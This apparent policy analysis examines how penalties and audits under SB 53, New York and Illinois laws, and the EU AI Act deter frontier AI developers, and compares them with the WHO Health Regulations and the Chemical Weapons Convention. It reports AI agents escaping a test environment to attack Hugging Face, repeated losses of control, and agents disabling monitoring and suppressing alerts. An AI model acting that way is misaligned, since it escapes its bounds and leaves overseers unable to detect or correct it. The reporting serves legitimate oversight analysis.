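New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement, a structure modelled on New York's. A year without the statement would cost a developer $365,000, though the Illinois Attorney General could probably seek more because the state also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model there without one.

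The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above €500 million. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, Broadband Breakfast reports.

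Penalties can be compared with the revenue of a large AI developer. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), cited one unnamed source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. An annualised figure projects recent sales over a whole year, so actual revenue over 12 months may be very different.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Time in which a $65 billion company earns that much |
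|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| EU: AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| H.R. 9917 (bill) | $2 million a day | 16 minutes for each day of breach |
| H.R. 9917 (bill), defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 2.7 hours for each day of defiance |

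### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain, *G*, exceeds the expected penalty, *q* × *F*, where *F* is the penalty and *q* is the chance that the government discovers the breach and secures that penalty.

Suppose the company with $65 billion in annual revenue can release a model two weeks early by skipping a test that its framework requires. If the model adds 5% to revenue, the two weeks bring in $125 million. If a fifth of that is profit, the company gains $25 million. These assumptions are illustrative but not extreme for a company of this size.

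A $1 million or $3 million fine could not deter this breach even if the state were certain to discover it. For fines to deter it in California, the Attorney General would need to prove more than 25 violations, or more than 100 if the chance of a penalty were one in four. SB 53's penalty clause has no rule for counting violations, so a developer that skips one test on one model might have committed one violation, or one for each day the model was on sale.

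The maximum European fine of $1.95 billion would deter the same breach if the chance of a penalty exceeded about 1.3%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and if the company expected a tenth of it, the chance would have to exceed 12.8%. The maximum also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours a very fast-growing company. If the company's turnover had been only $10 billion that year, its maximum fine would be $300 million.

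Shutdown orders need larger penalties because obeying them costs more. If half the company's revenue came from one model, it would lose $89 million in sales each day the model was offline, over four times the highest daily fine in H.R. 9917. The company would save some computing costs by obeying, and a court could punish continued defiance in other ways, but the fine alone might not be enough to make it comply.

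The formula leaves out many of the consequences that worry a company. A proven lie about safety could drive away customers and staff, prompt lawsuits from people it harmed, and lead lawmakers to pass stricter rules. These consequences could easily cost a well-known developer more than $3 million. But they also depend on someone discovering the breach, so they do little to deter a company that expects to keep it secret.

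### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models within a month of gaining them in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests by 26 August.

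Besides its questions on safety and security, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about transparency and copyright, according to Mondaq. These companies had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. A spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

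The companies may not have had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. If the request is made by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. If the same distinction applies to models, a company with something to hide could have ignored the simple request and waited for a formal decision.

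By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to the news site Arab 48. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. It does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted a model under the new powers. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of fines is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. It has imposed large penalties under other digital laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which governs competition on large online platforms, according to etailment.

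### A disputed breach of SB 53

The first public allegation under SB 53 came weeks after the act took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating and that the company had not applied them, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

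OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, although the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

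The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no lawsuit under SB 53 has become public. In a lawsuit, a court would have to decide what a company meant by a rule it wrote for itself, and the best-informed witnesses would be the company's own staff. California could reduce this difficulty by barring developers from relying on interpretations they first published at or after a model's release.

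### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July led to stronger action, though under older laws. In early August several state attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment was actually isolated, in a letter to the company published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

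California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is, broadly, something that harms or endangers the community at large.

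The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

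A court has yet to test these allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

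The attack triggered no disclosure duty under SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* confirms, so the law would have been a poor basis for a case about the failure to report it. The state might still have argued that OpenAI broke its own framework, since the complaint accuses the company of ignoring internal policies, but that would depend on whether those policies were part of the published framework.

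The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000. If it counted one for each misled customer, a million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

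The investigation also shows how little a subpoena can produce. According to the complaint, OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders. The company says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. An auditor with a legal right to internal records might have obtained more, and before an accident.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An agency official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law, and the agency would still have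 to link any safety failure to an unfair or deceptive practice.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has enforced compulsory audits of algorithms for longer, under Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to score or screen job applicants have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation.

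Few employers appear to have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does so. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, has concluded that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

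New York City did little to check compliance with Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test the complaint process, three quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

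The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors did not prove each breach, but the gap is too large to explain by a few borderline judgements.

The small chance of a penalty was probably a bigger problem than the size of the fines. At $1,500 a day, a year of violations would cost an employer almost $550,000, enough to worry many businesses, but penalties were so unlikely that even a tenfold increase in the fine might have changed little.

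Frontier developers are easier to supervise than employers in one respect, because officials should notice a missing Illinois audit quickly. There are few such developers, the thresholds for computing and revenue leave less room for argument than "substantially assists", and one official can check all their websites in an afternoon. Judging an audit's contents takes more expertise, and the city's department struggled even to decide whether an employer had complied.

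### Audit findings that nobody has to fix

Illinois sets no deadline for adopting an auditor's recommendations. If a developer ignores them, the Attorney General can sue over the original breach. The penalty is at most $1 million for a company's first breach, and it does not increase over time.

The act already enforces its disclosure statement requirements with a daily fine, and legislators could do the same for uncorrected audit findings. For example, a developer might have 60 days to correct a material deviation or explain why it disagrees, and then pay $500,000 for each day of further delay. Fifty days of fines would cancel out the $25 million gain in the earlier example.

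### One enforcer with a small staff

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California's act does not expressly bar them, and its whistleblower section lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

A single enforcer can apply the law consistently and spare developers many weak lawsuits. But if that official lacks interest, money or political courage, nobody else can enforce the law. An attorney general may hesitate to sue one of the state's largest employers, or may sue an unpopular company to win votes. Letting a second public body sue, such as a large city's legal office, would reduce the dependence on one person without giving everyone the right to sue.

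Crowell & Moring reports that two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents. Such lawsuits can compensate the victim of a hacking incident, such as Hugging Face, but they are less useful against a company that skipped a safety test, because the lapse may not have caused anyone a loss yet.

Staffing may be the tighter limit on enforcement. California's complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. More people may have worked on the case, but the same office also enforces the rest of the state's consumer law. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, Latham & Watkins notes, so its agency can hire as the work grows without waiting for the state budget. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48, and is building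 secure environments where it can test models itself.

### Models that never reach the public

The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and several laws are weakest before release. Under SB 53, officials learn about internal use mainly from the developer's confidential summaries. The law firm O'Melveny points out that a large developer that fails to send them risks a penalty. But officials would struggle to notice that a summary had left out a dangerous experiment.

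Internal use can also weaken the monitoring that enforcement depends on. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Such an event might qualify as a reportable deception in California, but the developer would have to judge how much it increased catastrophic risk, and could reasonably expect nobody outside the company to check that judgement.

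In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent disabling monitoring inside the company or copying its own weights to an unauthorised server there.

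California's expert panel recommended broader incident reporting within 48 hours, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and disclosure of the computing power developers use to automate AI research, CalMatters reports. Protecting contractors matters because they may run tests that few permanent employees see. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's internal use, but only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

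### Developers in other countries

A fine is hard to collect from a company with no staff or property in the country that imposes it. An American state could win a judgment against a Chinese developer and never receive the money. The developer might settle if it wanted to keep American customers, but a company that only publishes free model weights has few customers to lose.

The EU has more practice regulating foreign developers, since they make up most of the leading developers it oversees. It expects providers to appoint a representative whom officials can contact. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received the EU's requests for information. If a company refuses to pay a fine, the Commission can restrict its model in a market that few large developers would abandon. This threat is also ineffective once a model's weights are in circulation.

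### Federal preemption and safe harbours

The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, a power known as preemption. According to MLex (2026), the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning frontier risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. A state that wanted stricter audits than federal law required could not have imposed them.

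On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, which would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of H.R. 9917, would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting an audit bill that would also set a floor.

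Whether federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for state audit rules affects enforcement as much as the content of the rules. Under a ceiling, which states could not exceed, a weak federal regulator could leave the whole country without effective supervision. Under a floor, which states could build on, several enforcers would remain. Developers could fairly complain that a floor exposes them to different audits of the same model in different states. Congress could address this by requiring every state to accept the same audit report, while letting each state sue over the findings.

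Preemption might not have stopped California's lawsuit. Bonta relied on laws that apply to every business, while the FRONTIER Act's original wording targeted new obligations on particular AI subjects. OpenAI could have argued that a court order requiring monitoring was such an obligation, but it is uncertain whether that argument would have succeeded.

The states have also prepared for federal rules through safe harbours, which treat a company as compliant if it follows an approved alternative. The safe harbours in California and New York cover only incident reporting, while the one in Illinois also covers risk assessment and audits. Wilson Sonsini explains that a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it also violates the Illinois act. The state can therefore seek a penalty even if federal officials do nothing.

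Courts can suspend enforcement of state AI laws without action by Congress. Colorado signed a narrower AI law in May 2026, but a court order in xAI's lawsuit against the earlier law was still suspending enforcement in June, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Wilson Sonsini thinks Illinois's audit requirement may make the state more exposed to a federal challenge than California or New York.

### The case for light penalties

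Heavy fines could make safety frameworks worse. The state laws punish developers for breaking promises they chose to make, so large fines also discourage ambitious promises. If California had fined OpenAI $500 million over GPT-5.3-Codex, other developers' lawyers would probably have deleted every specific commitment they could. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described SB 53's minimum as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicating honestly about it. With a minimum this low, the law depends on developers being willing to promise more than it requires.

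Fines can also discourage developers from being candid. California learned of more than 80 losses of control because OpenAI disclosed the number, and the state then used it in a lawsuit. Another developer might respond by counting fewer events as losses of control or keeping poorer records. Aviation regulators have long faced this problem, and some treat honest mistakes more leniently when pilots report them promptly.

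Another reason to keep penalties low is that the field is immature. BSA, a software industry group, told MLex that California was moving ahead while AI standards were still developing. It is unfair to impose a ruinous fine on a company for choosing the wrong test when experts disagree about the right one. Lower penalties may also be necessary to pass a law at all. California's legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 tenfold before it became law, a year after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill.

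These arguments support small fines for honest mistakes, especially those a company reports itself, but not for knowingly lying to the public or hiding an incident from the state, because neither immature standards nor a wish for candour excuses deliberate concealment. SB 53 already exempts false statements made in good faith, so legislators could raise the penalty for other false statements without threatening careful developers. A maximum fine of 1% of annual revenue for deliberate falsehoods would be $650 million for the company with $65 billion in revenue, enough to deter the $25 million breach if the chance of a penalty exceeded 4%.

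## The International Health Regulations: states that grade themselves

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement that requires states to be able to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. Each state judges for itself whether it meets this requirement, much as a Californian AI developer judges whether it has followed its own framework. The Regulations also set a deadline and allowed two extensions. They have been in force since June 2007, so their results are easier to judge than those of any AI law.

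The World Health Assembly, where the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, adopted the current Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. The previous version had come to cover only cholera, plague and yellow fever, but the new one covers any event that could become an international health emergency, whatever its cause. It binds every WHO member that did not opt out in time, and by 2020 it had 196 parties, according to *The Failure of ‘Core Capacities’ Under the WHO International Health Regulations* (Bartolini, 2020).

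### What states had to build, and by when

The abilities that the agreement demands are called *core capacities*. Articles 5 and 13 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) make them compulsory, and Annex 1 lists them by level:

- Local health services must notice when disease or deaths exceed the expected level, report this at once and take the first control measures.
- Regional authorities must confirm such reports and pass urgent ones to the national level.
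- The national government must assess every urgent report within 48 hours, notify WHO where necessary, and supply specialists, laboratory analysis and equipment at any hour.
- Designated airports, ports and land crossings must have medical care for ill travellers, trained inspectors and arrangements for quarantine.

An outsider could time the 48-hour assessment. Most of the other items have no threshold, and the annex does not specify how many laboratories or trained staff a country needs.

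Each state had two years to assess whether its existing institutions met these minimum requirements, and then had to plan how to fill the gaps. The capacities had to be in place within five years, by June 2012. A state could then get two extensions, neither of which required it to have built any of the missing capacities. For the first, which lasted two years, it had to report a "justified need" and an implementation plan to WHO, and nobody had to approve the request. The second, of up to two years, was harder to get, at least on paper. The state had to show "exceptional circumstances" and submit a new plan, and WHO's Director-General decided after taking advice from a committee of experts.

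Article 54 requires states to report to the World Health Assembly on how they are implementing the Regulations, and the Assembly made these reports annual in 2008. But the Regulations contain no penalty for missing the deadline and, unlike some arms control treaties, give nobody a right to inspect.

States did accept outside checks on outbreaks. WHO may act on unofficial reports of an outbreak by asking the government concerned to verify them, and the government must reply within 24 hours. WHO has no similar power to question a government's claim that its laboratories work. It can certify that an airport or port meets the requirements, but only if the state asks.

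### The deadlines of 2012, 2014 and 2016

WHO reported that 74 states had carried out their assessments by November 2007, less than five months after the Regulations took effect. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) shows that building the capacities went much more slowly. It includes the report of the expert committee on second extensions, which counted the 193 states that shared the 2012 deadline.

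| Date | Declared that they met the requirements | Sought more time | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012, original deadline | 42 | 118 | 33 |
| November 2014, after the first extension | 64 | 81 | 48 |

Bartolini puts the number of states that failed to report in 2012 at 38, but the committee's totals leave room for only 33.

Two extra years added 22 states to the compliant group and 15 to the group that had done neither. The second extension seems to have achieved even less in its first year. At the end of 2015, 65 of 192 countries had met all the requirements.

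The last extensions ended in June 2016, and no more were available. Bartolini reports that shortly before then, the Director-General acknowledged that many countries had not established the capacities, without saying which ones. States that still needed more time faced no consequences.

Governments had good reason to expect leniency. In August 2013, ten months before the first extensions ran out, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2013) anticipated that many states might ask for another. A state without an extension risked nothing, whereas an American railway in the same position risked a daily fine. This may be why 48 states did not ask for an extension.

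### Why every request succeeded

The Assembly had tried to make the second extension more demanding. According to the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, it asked for criteria for future extensions. It took note of a set of criteria in 2013.

Thirteen experts met in Geneva for two days in November 2014 to advise on the 81 requests, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa. Governments had cited shortages of money and staff, wars, natural disasters, and vaccination campaigns that competed for the same resources. The plans they sent varied in completeness.

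The committee advised the Director-General to grant every request, including any that arrived later. In her reply to each state, she was to note whether it had sent a plan with its request and whether the plan met the Assembly's criteria. A state with a poor plan, or none, would still get its two-year extension, even though the Regulations had made the plan a condition. The requirement of "exceptional circumstances" also became meaningless, since more states were claiming such circumstances than had met the deadline.

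This advice has a reasonable defence. A refusal would have put a state in breach of the Regulations without bringing its laboratories any closer to completion. The committee hoped that WHO's regional and country offices would use the letters to agree priorities with each government and help it find money.

But the committee had an option between refusing a request and granting it in full. The Regulations allow a second extension "not exceeding two years". The Director-General could therefore have given a state without a plan six months and the remainder once it submitted one, which would have given the government a reason to write it.

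The committee listed a focus on extending deadlines, rather than expanding capacities, among the main obstacles to progress. It also found that states' self-assessments varied in quality and reliability. It wanted WHO to go beyond "implementation checklists" by reviewing how countries had handled real outbreaks, and to develop options that combined self-assessment with peer review and voluntary external evaluation. It proposed reminders and offers of help for the 48 states that had not reported, and noted that some of them might have met the requirements.

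### The annual questionnaire

States first reported on a form that WHO developed in 2010. It had more than 250 questions, mostly yes-or-no, some as specific as whether laboratory staff were trained to ship infectious samples.

In May 2018 WHO offered states a revised self-assessment form (PAHO, 2021). It has 24 indicators for 13 capacities, including surveillance, laboratories, food safety and radiation emergencies. For each indicator, the government ticks one of five levels. On emergency resources, for example, a state can claim level three if it keeps inventories of its health resources, and level five if it regularly tests and updates its arrangements for mobilising them. It does not have to attach an inventory or a test result.

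The shorter form made reporting easier. WHO received 127 reports in 2016, 189 in 2018 and 173 in 2019. Bartolini argues that the form also became less informative because it dropped most of the detailed benchmarks. He suspects that the states' poor record discouraged strict criteria, which would have drawn more attention to their failures.

WHO publishes the scores, but nobody reviews them critically, discusses them with the government or visits the country to check. A state faces no consequences if its report is late, incomplete or missing.

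The scores still had some value. In 2018, about two thirds of states had overall scores between levels one and three, based on their own reports and some additional WHO data. Governments were therefore willing to admit weaknesses, perhaps because doing so carried no penalty and might attract aid. The self-assessments showed that the world as a whole was badly prepared, but they were less reliable for judging whether a particular state that claimed to be ready really was.

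### The Joint External Evaluation

Impatient with the Regulations, the United States and 26 other countries started a separate initiative, the Global Health Security Agenda, in 2014. It developed a way for outsiders to assess a country's preparedness and tried it in six countries. WHO built on this work and adopted its own version, the Joint External Evaluation, in February 2016.

The state first assesses itself. A team of outside experts then visits, examines documents and reviews the state's performance in 19 technical areas, using 49 indicators and about 200 questions. By 2020 WHO had organised 112 of these visits.

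The government controls much of the process. It decides whether to have an evaluation, and it must approve the experts and the method. WHO publishes the report on its website only if the government agrees. In 2020, the public could read 96 of the 112 reports. Some of the other 16 may have been unfinished, but a government could keep a bad result private.

Bartolini cites three studies that compare the external scores with the ones states gave themselves. He bases his estimate of the difference, around 20%, on a 2018 study by Tsai and Katz, and attributes it largely to governments overrating their own performance. Tsai and Turbat reported in 2020 that the gap was especially wide in states that do badly on indexes of civil liberties and the rule of law. Kandel found in a 2019 article in WHO's epidemiological journal that the gap had recently narrowed, which he credited partly to the new form.

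These comparisons may overstate the gap in some ways and understate it in others. Until 2018 governments answered yes or no while the visiting experts used a five-level scale, so part of the gap may come from the difference in scales. The countries compared had all volunteered for a visit, and those with the most to hide may not have volunteered. The experts also started from the government's own assessment and may have deferred to it, in which case the true gap would be larger. The gap may have narrowed later because governments had become more honest, or because they had copied the experts' scores into their next report.

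WHO wanted to make more use of independent findings. WHO (2016) proposed five-year national action plans and said it would use objective assessments to give priority to vulnerable countries with low capacity. The Assembly welcomed a similar strategic plan in 2018, but Bartolini notes that the Assembly's final decision toned down the references to external review.

### High scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first global test of these scores. In its 2016 external evaluation, the United States scored four or five out of five on almost every indicator. The exceptions were radiation emergencies, communication with affected communities, and surveillance of diseases that spread from animals. The pandemic still hit the country severely, and Bartolini observes that the same was true of other high-scoring states.

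Bartolini's examples show that a high score did not guarantee protection, but not that the scores had no predictive value. He was writing in 2020, when the pandemic was far from over, and he offers no statistical test. He also stresses that national authorities' political and technical choices played a critical role. An evaluation can establish that a country has laboratories and an emergency plan, but not whether its leaders will use them.

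A statistical test would have to compare many countries and allow for differences in age, since COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. It would also have to account for bias in the official figures. A country with good laboratories finds more of its cases and attributes more deaths to the right cause, so it can look worse than a country that hardly tests. Studies of excess deaths, which count all deaths above the normal number, avoid much of this bias, but many poor countries do not register deaths reliably.

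The self-assigned scores are even harder to test, because a failure to predict results could mean either that governments exaggerated or that the indicators measure the wrong things.

### Bad law or too little money

Bartolini blames much of the failure on how the Regulations were drafted. States had to meet minimum requirements that Annex 1 never defined precisely. WHO's guidance did not settle the matter, because WHO moved from a detailed checklist to a much looser form in 2018, then published detailed benchmarks again in 2019. Without a clear standard, nobody could easily prove that a state had failed, and no institution was responsible for doing so. Governments facing more immediate problems therefore had little reason to prioritize preparedness.

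He therefore proposes writing measurable standards into Annex 1, replacing the annual report with a more thorough one every two or three years, and making external evaluation compulsory every four or five years. States that fell short would have to produce a plan with milestones.

In *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities*, David Legge (2025) argues that poor countries are under pressure to pay for something that mainly protects people elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a government can spend $10 million either on laboratories, which would save 1,000 healthy years of life at home and 9,000 abroad, or on childhood vaccines, which would save 5,000 at home. A government that puts its own citizens first would choose the vaccines, even though the laboratories would do twice as much good overall. The countries that stand to gain the 9,000 years have a strong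 reason to pay for the laboratories.

The Regulations do little to make states pay for strengthening core capacities. Article 44 of the 2005 text obliges states to help one another raise money only "to the extent possible". Nearly 80% of WHO's budget came from voluntary contributions, many of them reserved for particular purposes. The World Bank has estimated that strengthening the core capacities worldwide would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. An early estimate put the loss from COVID-19 at up to about $5 trillion, although better preparation would have prevented only part of that loss.

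The record of 2014 gives some support to both accounts. States often cited wars, disasters and shortages of money in their requests, although nobody audited those explanations. Poverty is a less convincing reason for 48 states not replying to WHO, since a letter costs very little. The rise in reporting after 2018 shows that changing the rules can change behaviour, but the change was in paperwork, and a country can fill in a shorter form without hiring more epidemiologists.

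Bartolini and Legge also disagree less than their titles suggest. Bartolini counts the weak duty of assistance as one of the legal defects and wants more aid, tied to progress that outsiders can verify. Legge accepts that states should answer for what they have agreed to do, but he objects to rich countries pressing for inspections when they hoarded vaccines during the pandemic and have not provided adequate funds. Donors need some evaluation to tell whether their money has produced a working laboratory, but external evaluation without funding would mostly document shortages that poor governments already know about.

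### What changed in September 2025

The World Health Assembly amended the Regulations in June 2024, and WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the new text. Governments had ten months to reject it, and it took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments had longer to decide, and the new text was due to apply to them from September 2026 unless they rejected it.

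The amendments create a committee of all the parties for oversight, which must meet at least once every two years, and a smaller subcommittee to give technical advice. The committee is meant to help states learn from one another and cooperate, but its role is "facilitative and consultative in nature only", and it must work in a "non-punitive" manner. It must adopt its terms of reference by consensus, so a few unwilling governments could keep them weak.

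Each state must also have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. This responds to the 2014 experts, who found that the offices responsible for contact with WHO often lacked authority and that other ministries left the work to the health ministry.

The financial changes are more substantial. States must maintain or increase domestic funding "as necessary", within the limits of their law and available resources. A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism will analyse what countries need, identify sources of money, help governments apply for it and seek voluntary contributions. No state has to pay a fixed amount into it. The mechanism could help a poor country find funds it does not know about, but it cannot replace money that donors decide not to give.

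External evaluation remains voluntary. WHO has also been developing a peer review, in which governments examine one another's preparedness, and held the first global session in February 2024. Legge expects this review to become compulsory eventually, but the amendments do not require it.

### Claims and extensions without proof

In 2014, 64 states declared that they met the requirements, and WHO had no way to confirm it. Low scores are easier to believe, because a government seldom gains by understating its readiness, except perhaps to obtain aid. An organisation with few inspectors could therefore largely accept the low scores and send its experts to the states that claim to be ready. The Joint External Evaluation instead sends experts to the states that invite them.

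Some checks would also be cheap. With each government's advance agreement, WHO could send it a fictional outbreak report at some point during the year and measure whether the national authorities assessed it within 48 hours. States had carried out 128 simulation exercises of various kinds by 2020. But these were voluntary, and the extensions were over by then, so a successful exercise could not earn a state more time.

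The extensions failed in a different way from the deadline itself. American railways had to install their equipment to qualify for an extension, but a state needed only a plan, and in the second round not even that. Once the extra time had run out, states no longer had to have a plan. Bartolini finds it odd that the Regulations required a plan from states that wanted an extension but not from states that had used up both extensions and still fallen short.

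WHO could have asked for modest proof at each stage without excluding poor countries. The first extension might have required a finished assessment and a contact office reachable at any hour. The second might have required proof that samples from the provinces reached a competent laboratory within a few days. A government that could not afford even this would at least have identified what it lacked, and donors could have paid for it during the extension. Instead, many states received four extra years with no assurance of funding for the work.

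## Treaties with inspectors and dated targets, and what they offer AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy their chemical weapons by fixed dates and gave inspectors the right to count the weapons and watch their destruction, whereas WHO could not check whether a state's laboratories worked. Russia and the United States, which held the most weapons, still missed the final date by years, but the treaty remained in force.

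### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. The verification annex, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, requires each state to first declare the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site and a diagram showing the bunkers. For each weapons factory still standing, the OPCW text also requires a flow diagram of the process and an inventory of equipment. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find on site, and they stay at a destruction plant for as long as it operates.

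States that belonged from the start had to destroy at least 1% of their most dangerous weapons, such as those containing sarin or mustard agent, by April 2000, 20% by April 2002, 45% by April 2004 and all of them by April 2007. They had to destroy less dangerous chemicals and unfilled munitions within five years, in equal yearly amounts, according to the copy of the annex on acts.co.za.

A state that wanted more time had to apply a year before the 2007 deadline. According to the extract in *Order of destruction*, the request had to state the length of the extension, the reasons for it and a detailed plan. The treaty's 41-state Executive Council made a recommendation, and the Conference of all the parties decided. Any extension had to be no longer than necessary, carry conditions and end by April 2012. These terms were much stricter than those WHO applied in 2014, when even a state without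 a plan could get two more years.

The system worked fairly well for smaller stockpiles. South Korea and India, with about 2,000 tons each, finished in July 2008 and March 2009, both within their extensions, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Albania, with 16 tons, told the Council two days before its 2007 deadline that it would be late. It never asked for an extension, so it technically broke the treaty, but it finished that July.

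### Two great powers miss the last deadline

Russia had declared about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. At the end of 2011, four months before the final deadline, Russia had destroyed 60% of its stock and the United States 90%. Russia finished on 27 September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years late.

The United States took about twice as long as Russia to destroy the rest of its stockpile, although it had only roughly 3,000 tons left and Russia had roughly 16,000. The last American weapons were in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents had opposed incineration and the army had to build plants that used other methods. Federal law also prevented the army from moving the weapons to existing plants in other states. A country that reports 90% completion can still have the hardest part of the work ahead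 of it.

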